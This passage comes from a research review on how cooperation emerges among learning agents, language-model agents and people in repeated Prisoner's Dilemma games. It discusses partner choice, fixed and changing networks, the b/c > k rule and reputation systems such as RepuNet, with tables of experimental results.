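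In their population, though, a cheat may not have a cooperative partner in the second round, because a Tit-for-Tat player responds to the first defection by defecting. If only half its partners cooperate in that round, a cheat averages 2 points a round rather than 3. The pool of available agents also contains more than its share of defectors, as in the calculation for Out-for-Tat. Retaliation and partner selection therefore both make the short initial loss more effective.

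When Russell and colleagues let agents learn a separate rule for the second round as well, most defected in the first two rounds and cooperated from the third. According to the table, this should deter cheating more reliably. Yet mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes, so the extra freedom did not improve the overall result. Russell and colleagues suggest that frequent switching and a greater variety of strategies made it harder for agents to learn which behaviour brought stable rewards. With a longer initial period of defection, agents also lose more reward whenever a partnership ends.

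Learning this behaviour took five million episodes, or 100 million rounds, which is far more experience than a firm's agent could afford to gain by being cheated in real transactions. Russell and colleagues note that the sensitivity of the results, including to errors, needs further study. An accidental defection would be especially harmful here if it ended a good partnership and sent both agents through the initial period again.

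### When a new partner's last move is known

Leung and Turrini earlier studied the same option to leave, but with agents that knew a new partner's previous move. The agents mostly learned to combine Tit-for-Tat with Out-for-Tat. They left defectors and retaliated against new partners that had defected against another agent.

A cheat could therefore leave its victim, but its next partner would still know its last move. In *Defection at First Sight*, by contrast, agents defect against every newcomer, including an honest agent whose partner has just cheated it. When two agents willing to cooperate meet this way, each gets 1 point instead of 3 under Axelrod's payoffs. Sharing even one past move could avoid this loss when that move was cooperative.

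But that record has the same weakness as image scores, because an agent's next partner can't tell whether it cheated or retaliated and then left. Without records, honest agents avoid this confusion but take the initial loss whenever they change partners. In the later experiment, agents treated existing partners much as they had in the earlier one, so the missing information mainly changed how partnerships began.

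### Language models with an exit option

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, let language models end a match after any round and move on to the next opponent. They tested three small open models, each in tournaments of six agents running on the same model. Each agent had too few rounds in total to play every match to its full length, so it had to decide which opponents to play for longer.

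The six agents played three kinds of tournament. In one, they all played one another for individual points. In another, they formed two teams of three and played only the opposing team. The third combined these, with matches within and between teams. Tonini and Galke ran each kind five times per model. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves overall, followed by the percentage in first rounds against new opponents.

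| Model | Individual tournament | Matches between teams only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 / 27 | 23 / 26 | 32 / 39 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21 / 29 | 13 / 29 | 43 / 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 / 61 | 59 / 71 | 55 / 65 |

In all nine combinations, the models cooperated at least as much in first rounds as they did overall. But learning agents that could leave a partner defected against strangers and cooperated later. The models' training may have given them a tendency to cooperate at first. This tendency would expose them to repeated exploitation if they met agents that cheat and leave.

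The experiment cannot show how the exit option affected cooperation, because every tournament allowed it. The differences in the table come from the team structure and the instructions, which told agents to maximise their own score, their team's score or both. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. Cogito cooperated most when it played only the opposing team, but it did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its cooperation may not reflect a strategy.

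Tonini and Galke did not compare scores, because agents that ended matches early played different numbers of rounds. They also did not report how often agents left or what their partners had done just before, so it is unclear whether the models left to escape defectors, as Out-for-Tat would, or to escape retaliation. Researchers could find out by running the same tournament with and without the option to leave and recording each departure and the moves before it.

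## Agents with fixed neighbours on a network

An agent on a fixed network keeps the same neighbours however it behaves, so any assortment has to come from the way strategies spread. If agents play their neighbours and sometimes copy one that earns more, a successful cooperator's strategy spreads to the agents beside it, and cooperators end up in clusters where they mostly help one another. Defectors at the edge of a cluster can still exploit it, but those surrounded by other defectors get nothing.

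This works only if agents copy their neighbours. If the firms that run the agents copied successful programs from anywhere in the population, the copies would be scattered across the network, and cooperators would be no more likely than defectors to have cooperative neighbours.

### The b/c > k rule

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, modelled a network in which each agent has k neighbours and either always cooperates or always defects. A cooperator loses c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b. At each step, a randomly chosen agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with those that have higher payoffs more likely to win it. Selection favours cooperation if b/c > k.

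This is because, when a cooperator and a defector compete for the same place, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, which gives it an extra b. But it also loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it is ahead by b − ck. With k = 4 and c = 1, a cooperator is one point behind at b = 3 and one point ahead at b = 5. The condition has the same form as r > c/b, with 1/k in place of r, so each additional neighbour weakens the assortment.

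The result depends heavily on how strategies spread.

| How strategies spread | Condition for cooperation | With k = 4 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent dies and its neighbours compete for its place | b/c > k | b > 4 |
| An agent keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour, favouring higher payoffs | b/c > k + 2 | b > 6 |
| An agent with a high payoff reproduces and replaces a random neighbour | None | Defectors always have the advantage |

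In the last case, a cooperator competes directly with the defector next to it. The help it gives that defector cancels out the benefit of having one more cooperative neighbour, leaving the cooperator with only the cost. Firms that copy the programs of successful trading partners come closest to imitation, so the stricter condition of k + 2 probably applies to them.

The calculation also assumes a population much larger than k and weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence which strategies survive. "Favours" here means only that a single cooperator among N agents has a better than 1/N chance of eventually taking over the population. With 100 agents, a chance of 1.1% would be enough, although cooperation would still die out almost every time. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, cooperation never had the advantage when b/c was below k, but the threshold was sometimes slightly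 higher than k.

Many real networks are uneven, with a few agents that have far more neighbours than the rest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, found that a cooperator with more neighbours is more likely to take over. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replaced k with an "effective degree", the number of neighbours an agent has in effect. Earlier work cited in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* found that uneven networks help cooperation considerably when payoffs strongly influence survival. But in the simulations in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, cooperation collapses abruptly on both even and uneven networks as the number of neighbours or the relative cost rises.

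### Learning agents on 300 networks

The theory applies to agents that copy their neighbours. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether the shape of a network also matters when agents learn only from their own rewards. The 32 agents used Q-learning. In every round, each agent played a randomly drawn neighbour after seeing that neighbour's latest move. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, and the rescaled payoffs were T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2 and S = −0.3.

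Son and colleagues generated 100 networks of each of three types and trained the agents for 100,000 rounds. They then measured how often both agents defected in the last 100 rounds. The table relates this frequency to the average path length, which is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs.

| Network type | How the links form | Share of games with mutual defection |
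|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Every pair has the same chance of a link, from 10% to 100% | Mostly 100% when the chance of a link was above 20% |
| Watts–Strogatz | Each agent starts with four links, some of which then move to random agents | Over 90% in some networks with paths shorter than 3, under 60% with paths longer than 3.5 |
| Barabási–Albert | Agents join one by one, linking mainly to those that already have many links | Over 80% in many networks with paths shorter than 2.5, at most 60% with paths longer than 3 |

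Mutual defection was therefore more common in denser networks and in networks with shorter paths. The figures are a weaker measure of cooperation in the sparse networks, because the games without mutual defection include those in which one agent exploited the other.

With b/c = 5, the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues puts the limit at five neighbours. In the Erdős–Rényi networks, a 20% chance of a link gives an agent about six neighbours, so defection took over roughly where the rule predicts. But agents in the Watts–Strogatz networks had only four neighbours on average, and many of those networks still ended in defection. The rule was not made for such agents, so its match with the Erdős–Rényi results may be a coincidence.

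### Why more neighbours led to defection

Son and colleagues explain the effect of density by comparing it with repeated play. Their agents valued each round at 99% of the one before it. Against a partner that always plays Tit-for-Tat, permanent cooperation is then worth 20 in total, while permanent defection is worth −19.5. If agents valued the next round at only 20% of the current one, the two would be worth the same. (That 20% is c/b, the threshold for w in the repeated game.)

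An agent with many neighbours keeps meeting opponents with different strategies, so it rarely plays a long series of games against retaliators. Son and colleagues think this has much the same effect as caring less about the future. The number of neighbours would not matter if they all retaliated, because each of them would see and copy the agent's latest move. But neighbours are much more likely to all be retaliators when there are few of them. If one agent in four retaliates, the chance that all of an agent's neighbours do is one in 16 with two neighbours and one in 4,096 with six.

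The Watts–Strogatz networks all had the same number of links, so density cannot explain the differences among them. Son and colleagues attribute these differences to path length. When an agent changes its strategy, its neighbours adapt first, then their neighbours, so defection reaches everybody sooner when paths are short. This is plausible, but moving links at random also breaks up groups of agents that are all neighbours of one another and gives some agents more neighbours than others, and either change could have contributed.

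### When agents know who their opponent is

In the second half of the study, all 32 agents could meet one another and each chose its own opponent, as in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues. Depending on the condition, agents saw each candidate's last one, five or ten moves. In half of the conditions, they also saw a code identifying each agent. Son and colleagues ran each of the six conditions 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

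Without identities, mutual cooperation became common at every record length. It spread fastest when agents saw only one move, levelling off after about 50,000 rounds, compared with about 100,000 for the longer records. A single cooperative move does not show whether an agent always cooperates or would retaliate, so a defector cannot tell whom it can safely exploit. Over five or ten moves, retaliators usually have some defections on their record, while unconditional cooperators have hardly any. Defectors could therefore identify the unconditional cooperators and exploit them until most had learned to retaliate.

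Showing identities reduced mutual cooperation much more when agents saw only one past move. With one visible move, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of games, then fell to about 20% and was still declining slowly at the end. With five or ten visible moves, it ended above 50%, not clearly different from the results without identities.

This is surprising because reciprocity usually becomes easier when agents can recognise one another. Son and colleagues attribute it to how much defectors and cooperators each have to learn. Few agents choose a defector as a partner, so it plays mainly against the one it has chosen and only has to learn to exploit that agent. Many agents choose a cooperator, so it meets several defectors in a round. If it treats each identity separately, it has to learn to retaliate against each one. A longer record makes agents rely less on identity and more on how a partner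 has behaved, so what they learn from one defector also applies to the next.

The earlier experiment partly supports this explanation. There, the network that chose partners could tell agents apart but the network that played could not, and cooperation emerged. The harm may therefore come from using identity to decide how to play, though the experiments also differ in other ways. The harm may also be specific to agents that learn by trial and error. A language-model agent with written notes on each partner could apply one rule, such as "retaliate against anyone who cheated last time", to all of them.

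### A smaller pool of opponents

Son and colleagues attribute the results in both halves of their study to agents facing a smaller variety of opponents. A sparse network limits an agent to a few neighbours, and partner selection leads it to play the same few agents repeatedly. In both cases, the agent has time to learn that cooperating with a retaliator is in its interest.

Their own result for identities shows that a small pool of partners is not enough for cooperation. Agents concentrated their choices of partner most when they saw identities and only one move, and they also cooperated least in that condition. One difference may be that links on a network run both ways. If a defector exploits a neighbour that has only two links, the neighbour meets the defector in about half of its games and can soon learn to retaliate. With partner selection, a defector can keep choosing the same victim,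 while the victim has to play everyone who chooses it.

### Two answers from experiments with people

People can both copy successful neighbours and reciprocate, so it was unclear whether the theory would apply to them. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran the largest experiment of its kind up to then, with 1,229 participants. They placed 625 on a square grid with four neighbours each and 604 on an uneven network with between two and 16 neighbours each. In each round, participants chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

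Cooperation started at around 60% on both networks and fell to around 30%. When the researchers gave participants new neighbours in every round, cooperation was low from the start. People ignored how much their neighbours had earned, although the theory requires them to copy neighbours who earn more. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when their neighbours did, and perhaps less likely. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues concluded that the network made no difference because people responded only to what their neighbours did.

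Two years later, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) found the opposite in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. They first had 109 students play 50 rounds on a ring with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation remained stable when neighbours stayed the same but declined when the researchers reshuffled the ring before every round. They then recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games and tested every combination of two, four or six neighbours (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. After an initial adjustment, cooperation held steady where b/c exceeded k and kept falling where it did not. Cooperators formed clusters only where b/c exceeded k, and in those games defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators.

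Rand and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments had not met this condition. One, for example, used a b/c of 3 with four neighbours. But the payoffs in the study by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues are equivalent to a b/c of 5.67, well above the four neighbours on the grid. Rand and colleagues suggest that the high-school students in that study may have experimented more, and they note that it ran each network only once. Experimenting matters because one person who defects for no reason can break up a cluster of cooperators. In Rand and colleagues' own games, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5% of the time when b/c exceeded k and 14% of the time when it did not.

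Another weakness of the 2012 study is that the same people played with fixed and with changing neighbours, one after the other. They cooperated about 8 percentage points more on average when their neighbours stayed the same, but the order of play could explain the difference. The evidence that people cooperate no more on an uneven network than on a grid is stronger, because different people played on each.

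The success of the b/c > k rule with people does not show that they copy successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that people keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it. With four neighbours and c = 1, a cooperator gives up 4 points a round. One cooperative neighbour makes up for this if b is 5, but it takes two if b is 3. People who play this way would therefore also do better when b/c exceeds k. The threshold would then come from their per-round strategy, and the network would matter mainly by keeping the same neighbours together.

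### Language models in the same experiments

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instructing the models to pretend to be people in a laboratory. It used groups of 8 and 25 agents, with five runs per condition. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs or the number of neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated more when it had few neighbours and a high b/c. But in the direct comparison, with two neighbours and b/c = 6, GPT-4 cooperated more with changing neighbours than with fixed ones, whereas people had cooperated more with fixed neighbours.

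GPT-4 defected more often as Han and colleagues replaced its cooperative neighbours with defectors. Both models also tended to alternate between higher and lower cooperation from one round to the next, which the researchers did not see in people. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both models are old and the study tested how well they imitated people rather than how they would act for a client.

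*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used the 2012 experiment as its benchmark. It kept the same networks and payoffs, and labelled the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. In each round, agents saw what their neighbours had done and earned in the previous round. Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. The rest of the study used the model closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4.

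The table compares its cooperation rates with those of the human participants. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how much individuals differed from one another.

| Network | Neighbours | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Fixed | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Grid | Changing | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven | Fixed | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Uneven | Changing | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

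The agents reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off, and with fixed neighbours they cooperated about equally on both networks. Some of this agreement comes from the choice of model, because the researchers picked Llama 4 for how well it matched on the grid. Fixed neighbours had no consistent effect on the agents, which cooperated slightly more with them on the grid and slightly less on the uneven network.

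The agents resembled people less closely in individual behaviour than in overall cooperation. In most conditions the agents were much more alike than the people were, and they reacted differently to their neighbours. On the grid, an agent's chance of cooperating again after cooperating differed from the human figure by 39 percentage points on average. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced this gap to 25 points. A population of agents can therefore cooperate about as much as people do while following quite different rules. This gives little reason to expect that the two would still cooperate at similar levels if somebody changed the payoffs or added a group of cheats.

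Successful strategies could not spread from one agent to another in either of these studies. In the theory, that spread is how a fixed network produces assortment. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) comes closer to the theory. Its 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on several kinds of network, following strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The prompts multiplied and mutated over 100 generations.

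Cooperation survived in all three languages and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links. It swung widely on complete networks, where every agent is linked to every other, and on star networks, where one central agent is linked to all the others. On most networks, more cooperative strategies also tended to be more successful, but not on complete or star networks.

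The instability of complete networks fits the theory, because cooperators cannot form clusters there. The star's instability is harder to explain by the number of neighbours, because 50 agents in a star have fewer than two each on average, which should be ideal for cooperation under the b/c > k rule. However, any two agents in a star are at most two links apart, and the outer agents all play only the central one, so a change in its strategy affects everybody at once. Son and colleagues suggest something similar about short paths, although their networks ended in steady defection rather than swings.

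The language of the prompts also mattered. Populations prompted in French were the most volatile, and those prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection, while those prompted in English kept a balanced mix of strategies. Cooperation was also more strongly linked to success in some languages than in others. Since the agents all ran on the same model, the wording of the strategies could change the outcome even when the pairing rule stayed the same.

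## Language-model agents that form and cut ties

A cooperator on a fixed network has to keep playing a neighbour that exploits it. If it can replace that link with another, the defector loses a victim and the cooperator may find a better partner. Other agents start to copy a defector if it keeps its partners long enough to earn more than the cooperators around it. Fewer do so when its partners leave sooner, because defecting then earns little.

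### Links that change faster than strategies

In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) calculated how quickly agents must change their links, relative to their strategies, for cooperation to prevail. They simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 30 links each, setting b = 2 and c = 1. Half the agents began with the strategy of always cooperating and half with the strategy of always defecting. At each step, the simulation updated either a strategy or a link.

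- In a strategy update, an agent compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and may copy the neighbour. The more the neighbour has earned, the likelier this is.
- In a link update, an agent linked to a cooperator wants to keep the link, and an agent linked to a defector wants to redirect it to one of the defector's other neighbours. If the two agents disagree, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to get its way. If both want to leave, one of them takes the link with it.

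Payoffs shifted these odds only slightly. If half of each agent's 30 neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns 0 and a defector earns 30, yet the cooperator still manages to redirect a link away from the defector 46% of the time.

The result depended on W, the number of link updates for each strategy update. When links never changed, cooperators died out, as expected from the b/c > k rule, which requires b/c above 30 here. When W exceeded about 4, cooperators eliminated the defectors, although b/c was only 2. Agents with more links needed a higher W because they had more to redirect. Near the threshold, the few surviving cooperators attracted so many links that they became hubs.

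Retaliation played no part in this, because each agent made the same move towards everyone until it copied another agent. The model therefore shows what changing partners can do without reciprocity. W is harder to estimate for language-model agents. Operators may replace an agent's instructions far less often than the agent changes partners, which suggests a high W. But the agent can change how it plays from one round to the next without copying anyone.

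### People who can change partners

*Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested the idea with nearly 800 volunteers. According to the *Harvard Gazette* (2011), the researchers divided them into groups of 20 to 30. Cooperation stayed high only when participants could update their links frequently. Participants tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, which gave everybody a reason to cooperate. In other experiments, groups of 24 people could propose and delete links at various rates, and they also cooperated more and earned more when they could change partners.

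In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) varied how quickly ties changed across 90 networks with 1,529 participants and found the most cooperation at intermediate rates. When ties changed slowly, people kept ties even to defectors. When ties changed very quickly, defectors reconnected to cooperators faster than cooperators could drop them.

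The chance to change partners also affects how people play. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that on changing networks, people's decisions to start cooperating did not depend on how their neighbours behaved. The researchers suspect that participants wanted to attract new partners, which can make cooperation worthwhile even for someone surrounded by defectors. Cooperators still tended to start defecting when their neighbours did.

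*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, by David Melamed and colleagues, comes closest to separating partner choice from strategy. It reports an experiment with 2,675 participants in which reputations influenced whom people chose as partners but not how much they cooperated. When participants could change partners, cooperation was high even if they knew nothing about one another's reputations. According to Northwestern University's summary of the study, cooperation was just as high in fixed networks when participants could choose a separate move for each neighbour.

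In many network experiments, a participant has to make the same move towards all neighbours, so retaliating against one defector also hurts every cooperator nearby. Cutting a link affects only the defector. Letting participants choose a separate move for each neighbour also solves the problem, which would explain why the two designs did equally well. Part of the benefit that researchers attribute to partner choice may therefore come from being able to single out a defector.

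### How RepuNet works

Simulated agents can use reputations to decide which links to keep. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes a model in which agents cut ties with partners of low reputation and look nearby for better ones. Free-riders lost their partners, and cooperation became high and stable. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a similar system for language-model agents, called RepuNet. It has no formula for calculating reputations. After each encounter, prompts take the agents through the following steps:

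1. Each agent writes a short opinion of its partner and scores it between −1 and 1. The prompt asks about trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence. If the agent already has an opinion of that partner, it updates it.
2. It also writes a "self-reputation", its view of how others see it.
3. It decides whether to form, keep or cut its link to the partner. Links run one way, so one agent may want to meet another again even if the other has dropped it.
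4. It decides whether to gossip about the partner and, if so, picks a listener from its network.
5. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, based partly on the gossiper's own reputation. It then updates its opinion of the absent agent and may cut its link to that agent.

Ren and colleagues tested the system with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The prompts described ten of them as self-interested and ten as altruistic, and nobody had any links at the start. There were three scenarios:

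- The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs.
- In the second, agents talked in pairs and decided after every five rounds whether to join a voluntary programme to save energy. Joining was inconvenient but helped to prevent power cuts for everybody.
- In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, whose funds then doubled. The trustee could share the proceeds as agreed or break the agreement.

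The researchers ran each scenario five times, ending each run once cooperation levelled off, so the number of rounds varied. The table gives the percentage of cooperation over the last five rounds, with the reported margins in brackets.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 (±4) | 85 (±3) | 98 (±2) |
| Without gossip | 90 (±4) | 81 (±4) | 96 (±1) |
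| Without reputations, but with gossip | 46 (±21) | 29 (±7) | 26 (±34) |
| Without either | 9 (±7) | 19 (±6) | 17 (±8) |

The effect appeared with more than one model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### What gossip and reputation each contributed

Removing gossip from the full system reduced cooperation by only two to four percentage points. In a group of 20, agents can soon form opinions of most others from their own dealings, so gossip adds little. It might matter more in a large population, where an agent rarely meets the same partner twice. Zhu and colleagues found that gossip raised cooperation in a game where no pair met twice.

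The gossip was also poorly suited to warning others about defectors. Ren and colleagues measured its tone in the energy scenario and found that about 90% of it was positive, and the agents that others discussed most tended to have good reputations. The researchers contrast this with gossip among people. Language models may be reluctant to speak badly of anyone, in which case a defector could go unmentioned for a long time.

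Removing reputations reduced cooperation far more. In Ren and colleagues' results, cooperation fell below 20% only when gossip was also removed, though they describe it as falling that far without reputations. With gossip but no reputations, agents still cooperated 46% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but results varied so much that five runs are too few for a reliable estimate.

No test removed only rewiring. Without RepuNet, agents still formed links, but they formed few in the Prisoner's Dilemma and linked to almost anyone in the energy scenario. The freedom to form links was therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. It remains unclear how reputations helped, because an agent used its opinion of a partner to decide both whether to keep the link and how to play. Removing reputations also removed the agent's view of its own standing.

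### Did the agents find better partners or play differently?

The cooperation rates suggest that much of the change came from how agents played. If all 20 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma equally often, a rate of 93% means that the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86% of the time, even if the altruistic ones always did. Under the same assumption, the altruistic agents cooperated at most 18% of the time without RepuNet. Grouping cooperators together could not have produced this difference without a change in how agents behaved. The calculation is less certain if isolated defectors played fewer games, because their moves would then count for less.

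This uncertainty does not arise in the energy scenario, where each agent decided for itself whether to join. With RepuNet, participation rose from 19% to 85%, so at least 70% of the self-interested agents must have joined. Exclusion was a weak threat there, because an agent that lost all its links would still benefit from a more reliable power supply. The agents more likely responded to what others thought of them, or to the prompts themselves, since asking an agent to rate its own willingness to help suggests that a good agent would help.

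To separate these effects, researchers could give agents the same opinions but assign their partners at random. They could also let agents see the opinions when choosing partners but not when choosing moves. In some runs, they could leave out the self-reputation. In CoopEval, models with records but random partners cooperated far less than RepuNet's agents. But CoopEval used different models, told them to maximise their own points and did not ask them to assess one another, so the gap does not measure how much partner choice contributed.

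The mixture of agents may matter too. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) tested two reasons people might cooperate on changing networks. Egoists might do so to attract and keep profitable partners, or cooperation might depend on people who already care about others. The researchers placed participants in networks of only egoists, only prosocial people, or half of each. Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet only with an even mixture. Agents that trade for companies may all have instructions to pursue their owner's interests, and we can't tell from RepuNet's results whether such a population would start to cooperate.

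### Eight agents on a changing network

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler design, without gossip or written reputations. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds, without knowing how many there would be. In each round, an agent either cooperated with all its neighbours, paying 5 cents for each so that each received 10, or defected against all of them. Each agent then considered one random change to its links, either cutting a link to a neighbour or adding one to an agent it wasn't linked to, after seeing the other agent's last move.

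The agents ran on four small, free models. In some groups, all eight agents used the same model, and in others, two agents used each model. The groups started on the three types of network that Son and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in mixed groups, followed by the percentage in groups with only one model.

| Model | Watts–Strogatz | Barabási–Albert | Erdős–Rényi |
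|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama3 | 97 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 87 / 86 |
| Gemma3 | 44 / 19 | 53 / 47 | 81 / 76 |
| Phi3 | 28 / 32 | 31 / 40 | 37 / 43 |

Cooperation varied much more from one model to another than it did for a given model between mixed and uniform groups. Gemma3 was the main exception, cooperating more than twice as often in mixed groups as in uniform ones on a Watts–Strogatz network. Mistral cooperated in every round when it played only copies of itself, so there were no defectors to cut ties with.

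In the mixed groups, agents mostly added links. The average number of neighbours rose from 2.5 to 5 on the Erdős–Rényi networks, from 3.5 to 5.75 on the Barabási–Albert networks, and from 6.25 to 6.5 on the Watts–Strogatz networks. In single-model groups, the cooperative models also gained links, but Gemma3's groups lost them.

This is a poor way to exclude defectors. At these payoffs, a constant cooperator loses money on any neighbour that cooperates less than half the time. Phi3 defected in most rounds, so the Mistral and Llama3 agents would have done better without it. On the Watts–Strogatz networks, agents had an average of 6.5 neighbours, which means that only two of the group's 28 possible links were missing on average. At least six of the eight possible links between the four Mistral and Llama3 agents and the two Phi3 agents therefore remained on average.

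Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on Erdős–Rényi networks to their random structure, but those networks also started with the fewest links. An agent with 2.5 neighbours pays about 12 cents to cooperate, compared with 31 cents for an agent with 6.25. If nobody cooperates in return, the first agent can keep cooperating for eight rounds, while the second runs out of money after three and then has to defect under the rules. The starting number of links could therefore explain some of the difference in cooperation.

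Instructions also had a large effect. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's. The large increase from an appeal to self-interest is odd. Perhaps any stated goal led these small models to reason about the benefits of cooperating, or perhaps they responded to the wording without working out the payoffs.

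With only eight agents, one unusual model can change the average considerably. More importantly, the experiment had no comparison group with fixed links, so it cannot show whether rewiring made the models more cooperative. It is still useful as a description of how four older models behave.

### Cutting a link and choosing the next partner

An agent that rewires must decide when to cut a link and whom to connect to next. In *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025), Weng and Lee tested these decisions separately with learning agents. Their main simulations had 50,000 agents with an average of four neighbours each. Agents learned how to play against each neighbour individually, so they could retaliate against one without hurting the rest. An agent could cut a link only if it had cooperated while the neighbour defected.

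With the full set of rules, cooperation exceeded 90% at most payoffs when agents could rewire after every round. It fell sharply in the harsher games when they had to wait 100 rounds. When they had to wait 10,000 rounds, it partly recovered, but only in the milder games. This is almost the reverse of what Shirado and colleagues found with people, so the best rewiring speed for one kind of agent may be a bad choice for another.

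Weng and Lee then tested each decision at a b/c of about 6.6:

- In one test, agents cut links at random but looked for a cooperator as their next partner. Nearly all cooperated when they could rewire every round, but the advantage disappeared as opportunities became rarer.
- In another, agents learned when to cut a link but got a random new partner. Cooperation stayed high at most speeds, with a dip at 100 rounds.

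Learning whom to leave therefore helped over a much wider range of conditions than finding good new partners, which helped only when agents could look for them often. This is encouraging for agents that know little about strangers, because they can decide when to leave from their own experience alone. In both tests, agents could also learn how to play and so could retaliate, which means the tests do not measure what rewiring would achieve without retaliation.

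### Who gets shut out

A system that isolates defectors can also isolate agents that have done nothing wrong. Newcomers are at risk because no other agent has an opinion of them. In RepuNet, gossip can persuade an agent to cut an existing link, but an agent cannot form a link with one it knows only from gossip. A newcomer therefore cannot get its first partner through a recommendation and has to wait for a chance meeting. All 20 agents in the experiments started without links, so none had to join an established cluster as a newcomer.

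False accusations are another danger. Ren and colleagues have listeners rate the credibility of gossip because gossipers may exaggerate or lie. But the rating depends partly on the gossiper's reputation, so listeners are more likely to believe a respected agent even when it is wrong. The accused cannot reply. If the listener cuts the link, the two may not meet again, which would leave the listener without new experience that could correct its opinion. The published experiments did not include deliberate false accusations, so it is unclear how well the credibility ratings would work against them.

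Honest mistakes can have the same effect, and they do more damage when rewiring is fast. Suppose an agent has ten partners, each of which cuts the link if the agent's last move was a defection. If all ten reconsider their links after every round, the agent loses all of them after a single accidental defection. If each has only a one-in-ten chance of reconsidering, the agent loses one partner on average. An agent that defects in every round would still lose about 65% of its partners within ten rounds. Slower rewiring therefore better separates persistent cheats from agents that made one mistake, but it gives the cheats more time to exploit their partners.

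An agent could investigate each accusation before it cuts a link, but every check takes computing time, and RepuNet already requires several judgements after each encounter. This burden may matter, since *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that in experiments with people, cooperation on changing networks can suffer when participants have to pay for information about others.

The harm from exclusion also depends on whether an agent can return. Santos and colleagues did not let any agent lose its last link, so no agent in their model is ever completely isolated. In the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, exclusion seems to have changed how some people behaved. *The Harvard Crimson* (2011) reports that participants who had refused to cooperate were about twice as willing to cooperate after others had excluded them. An excluded agent can show such a change only if another agent is willing to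 play with it again.

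## The same choices under different payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which most of the experiments so far used, defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Cooperators therefore need protection from defectors both when cooperators are rare and when they are common. In other games, the payoffs from the same two choices are ranked differently, and cooperators need less protection.

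### Two other games

In the Stag Hunt, which CoopEval also included, each player does best to match the other's choice, whether that is to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S. In the story that gives the game its name, as Kundu and colleagues describe it, each hunter can catch a hare alone, while hunting the stag promises much more but fails unless the other hunter joins in. Two agents would be in this position if both would gain from moving to a new data format together, but an agent that moved alone could not exchange any data.

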